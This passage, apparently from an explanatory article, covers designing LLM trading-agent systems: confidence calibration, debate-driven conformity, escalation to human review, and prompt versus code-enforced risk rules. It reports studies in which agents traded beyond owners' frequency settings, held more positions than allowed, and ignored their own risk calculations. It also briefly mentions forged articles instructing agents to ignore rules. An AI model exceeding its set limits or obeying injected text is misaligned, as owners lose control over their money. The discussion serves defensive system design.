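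A builder can correct an agent's stated confidence by recording how often past decisions at each confidence level were right, and using that frequency instead. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports one debate between GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi in which accuracy was 83.5 percent with this kind of correction and 80.1 percent with raw scores.

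Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer catches a share *r* of wrong decisions and blocks a share *b* of right ones, acting alone is better above

*p* = (*rL* − *c*) / (*rL* + *bG*)

With *r* = 60 percent and *b* = 10 percent, the threshold falls from 90 to 74 percent. A reviewer who guesses whether the stock will rise, catching 50 percent of bad trades and blocking 45 percent of good ones, is never worth $40 in this example. A person is more useful for questions that already have an answer, such as whether a takeover bid is genuine or whether the profit includes the sale of a warehouse. The order also needs a default in case nobody replies before the market opens. For a purchase, the obvious default is to stay in cash.

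### Confidence after a debate

A confidence threshold only works if the agent is right more often when it is more confident. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested this with three GPT-5.5 agents that had different roles, read the same text and debated once about whether it supported a claim. Answers given with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for answers given with a confidence of 0.6 to 0.7. Half of the claims were supported, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

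Correcting the scale would not make these agents much more useful. If the builder replaced "0.9 or more" with 58 percent, no decision at that level would pass the 90 percent threshold. That is safer than acting on false confidence, but every trade would then need human review.

Ji also measured how often a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one. Debate raised this rate slightly, from 53.5 percent before the agents read each other's arguments to 60.6 percent afterwards, where chance would be 50 percent. Bertalanič and Fortuna found the opposite. In more than half of their groups running on Qwen or Ministral, every agent reported exactly the same confidence, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

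Debaters with assigned sides are a worse source of confidence estimates. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 policy debates between ten models. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately estimated their own chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9 percent after the opening speech to 83.3 percent after the last. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both final estimates were 75 percent or more, although the two sides' actual chances had to total 100 percent.

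Underrating opponents does not fully explain the models' rising confidence, which still went from 64.1 to 75.2 percent when they debated copies of themselves. When they were told their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, their confidence started at 50 percent but rose to 57.1 by the end. The experiment measured confidence in winning, not in the truth of an answer, and the models date from early 2025. It is most relevant to designs like TradingAgents, where a bull and a bear researcher argue assigned cases. The bull's certainty after the debate is therefore not a reason to buy more Harrow.

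### Disagreement before the first exchange

Agreement between agents is useful evidence when they reach it separately. If one agent has only adopted another's answer, its vote adds no evidence, and a trading system that counts votes will overestimate how reliable the answer is. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies of a model with the same copies reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. Across three small models, debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often.

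They also tested when agents settle on an answer. They took cases where an agent had changed its answer, removed the reasoning it had written, and made the model answer at once. With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer matched the new one in 65.4 percent of cases when the agent had read its peers' responses, compared with 22.3 percent when it had reconsidered alone. The reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers is therefore often not a fresh check of their answer. This does not prove conformity, since a good argument can convince a reader immediately.

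Disagreement among the first answers is more informative. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether each of 600 programs was correct, and Shu ran the programs to check the verdicts. When the models voted without seeing each other's verdicts, the majority was right on 65.3 percent of the programs that split them four to three and on 85.5 percent of the rest.

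One round of debate removed most of this signal. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict throughout, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. After three rounds, every wrong decision was unanimous. The models' unreadable verdicts were mostly on disputed programs, so these 291 were easier than average.

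Conformity caused only part of the rise in unanimity. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them their peers' responses, unanimity rose 79.6 percent as much as it did in the full debate. When the models saw their peers' verdicts but not the reasons, it rose 91.5 percent as much. A builder who wants to use disagreement should therefore record it before the models reconsider at all, not just before they debate.

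Four-to-three splits made up 16 percent of the programs and contained about 34 of the majority's 107 mistakes, so a person who reviewed only those programs would miss about two thirds of the mistakes. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on its price. With the Harrow payoffs and a $40 review, even decisions that are right 85.5 percent of the time should go to a person. If a review cost $80, the threshold would fall to 80 percent accuracy, and only the closely split decisions should go to a person.

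### Rules for acting or asking

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud business and the bank HSBC developed a rule for whether a system should act or ask a person. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question and give a probability for every option, and software averages the probabilities. The software then uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off that the right option clears at least 95 percent of the time. On a new question, the system acts if exactly one option is above the cut-off. If several are, it sends those options to a person.

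Suppose the average for Harrow is 70 percent for holding cash, 25 percent for buying and 5 percent for selling short. With a cut-off of 30 percent, the system would hold cash. With a cut-off of 20 percent, it would ask the owner to choose between holding cash and buying. The experiment used far lower cut-offs. On engineering questions, the cut-off was 2.5 percent for the first answers and fell to 0.5 percent after three rounds of debate, because by then the agents gave some right answers almost no chance.

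The researchers tested the rule on 4,158 questions in eight subjects. After the debate, the agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 586 of them. The table compares ways of flagging those errors for review. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

| Reason to ask a person | Unanimous errors flagged | Right unanimous answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| More than one option above the calibrated cut-off | 81.9% | 31.9% |
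| Average probability of the top option below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Agents disagreed before the debate | 80.0% | 40–44% |

Reviewing the questions on which the agents initially disagreed worked about as well as using the calibrated list. This simpler rule caught nearly as many errors and needs no stated probabilities, but it led to more unnecessary reviews. The agents ended in unanimous error on 23.9 percent of the questions on which they first disagreed, compared with about 5 percent of those on which they agreed from the start.

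Calibration guarantees how often the right option is on the list, but not how often the system acts correctly. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, so a cut-off set in a calm year may be wrong in a market crash. The method can also leave little to automate. When the system could act as soon as one option remained, it handled 98.2 percent of the mathematics questions but only 6.2 percent of the law questions.

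Low confidence can also be a reason to start a debate instead of ending one. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) tested debate on identifying how arguments relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 answers and worsened 236. The gains came mostly from cases where the first judgement was uncertain. Where it was clear, 62 percent of the changes made the answer worse. Restricting debate to the least certain cases meant debating only 14 percent of all cases.

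The next step should also depend on what the agents disagree about. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes comparing the agents' reasoning as well as their decisions, and using the result to choose between deciding, gathering more information and escalating. If two agents disagree about Harrow because only one has read the filing, another search may settle it. If they agree on the facts but disagree about how much the owner should risk, only the owner can settle the question.

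### Rules in the prompt

Unlike confidence and disagreement, a fixed rule does not depend on what the models report. The simplest way to add one is to write it in the prompt. Wang tested such rules on GPT-5.6 Luna, which traded nine stocks and index funds in the three market periods of his benchmark, with two runs per period. He paired each run with one that did not have the added rule. The table gives the average change over the six pairs, in percentage points.

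| Rule in the prompt | Share in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 |
| 30% cash at all times | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 |
| 50% cash at all times | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 |
| Sell a stock 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| At most 25% in one stock | −7.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 |

The first rule lowered the share held in stocks in all six pairs, by about as much on its own as four risk rules did together. None of the changes in return was distinguishable from zero, and no rule improved the choice of stocks. Always keeping 30 percent in cash raised the return by 11.9 points in the falling market of 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, when prices recovered. The owner gets a less risky portfolio but misses part of any rise.

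Other instructions have failed. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, the DX Research Group reports on two fleets of agents that it built and runs. Agents in the second fleet could borrow to take larger positions, and the exchange liquidated, or forcibly closed, a position when losses had used up most of the money behind it. The group asked agents to work out how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents stated this distance in 45 percent of their decisions to open a position, but chose positions of the same size as before. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8 percent were liquidated, compared with 1.2 percent of the others, probably because bolder agents were more likely to state it.

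The difference may lie in what each instruction specifies. The cash rule names the quantity to change and gives a number, while the other instruction only requires a calculation. When users of the same fleet named a level of borrowing in their instructions, the agents followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.84.

Even a clear instruction may conflict with another one. Both fleets had a setting for how often to trade and a box for free text. In the first fleet, the setting limited the effect of insistent text. In the second, insistent text often led agents to trade far more than the setting allowed, so owners could not rely on the setting as a limit.

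### Rules in the code

Code can enforce the same cash rule. Before sending an order, it calculates how much cash would remain and rejects or shrinks any purchase that would leave less than 30 percent. The rule then holds even if the model fails to apply it or a forged article contains an instruction to ignore it, as long as the agents cannot change the code or its settings. This would also limit the damage from a corrupted risk manager, which could change nearly every decision in the tests by Na and colleagues.

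Fixed exits were the most valuable change that the DX Research Group measured. It compared the actual results of 6,400 positions with those of a rule that sells automatically after a loss of 2 percent or a gain of 4 percent. The rule improved results by 0.39 percentage points per position (95 percent interval, 0.21 to 0.57). About 60 percent of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. Most of the trades used simulated money, and none of the 16 exit rules tested made the fleet profitable.

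Another record comes from Hygentra, a company that sells trading with AI agents and so has an interest in showing that they follow rules. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,627 positions that four Hygentra agents closed between February and August 2026, 18 percent of them with real orders. For each position, the model set a stop, a price at which to sell at a loss. Of the total losses, 97.5 percent stayed within these stops, and the agents did not set wider stops after losing.

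The company's software, not the model, carried out the exits, so the 97.5 percent mainly measures how well the code worked, though the company presents it as discipline that human traders lack. The models also did not widen their stops, which is better evidence of discipline because they chose the stops themselves. People trading through the same software might have done as well, but the study did not include such a group.

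Keeping to the rules did not make an agent profitable. One of the four agents lost an average of 0.043 percent per trade. Naja and colleagues calculated that it would still have lost 0.023 percent if every loss had ended exactly at its stop. Its average gain (*G*) was 1.24 times its average loss (*L*), so it had to win *L*/(*G* + *L*), or 44.6 percent, of its trades to break even, but it won only 42.5 percent.

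Enforcement can also fail. Each Hygentra agent was supposed to hold at most five positions, but one held up to seven and stayed above the limit for 28 days. In August, a wrong setting disabled the automatic exits for almost two weeks while the company moved its systems. In the DX fleet, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders over 48 hours. The DX Research Group recommends sending the purchase and its protective order as a single step, so neither goes through without the other.

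A stop order also cannot guarantee the price of the sale. If Harrow closes at $20 and opens the next morning at $17, a stop set at $19 will sell at about $17. Of these limits, only the cap on position size still works overnight, and the code has to apply it before the agent buys.
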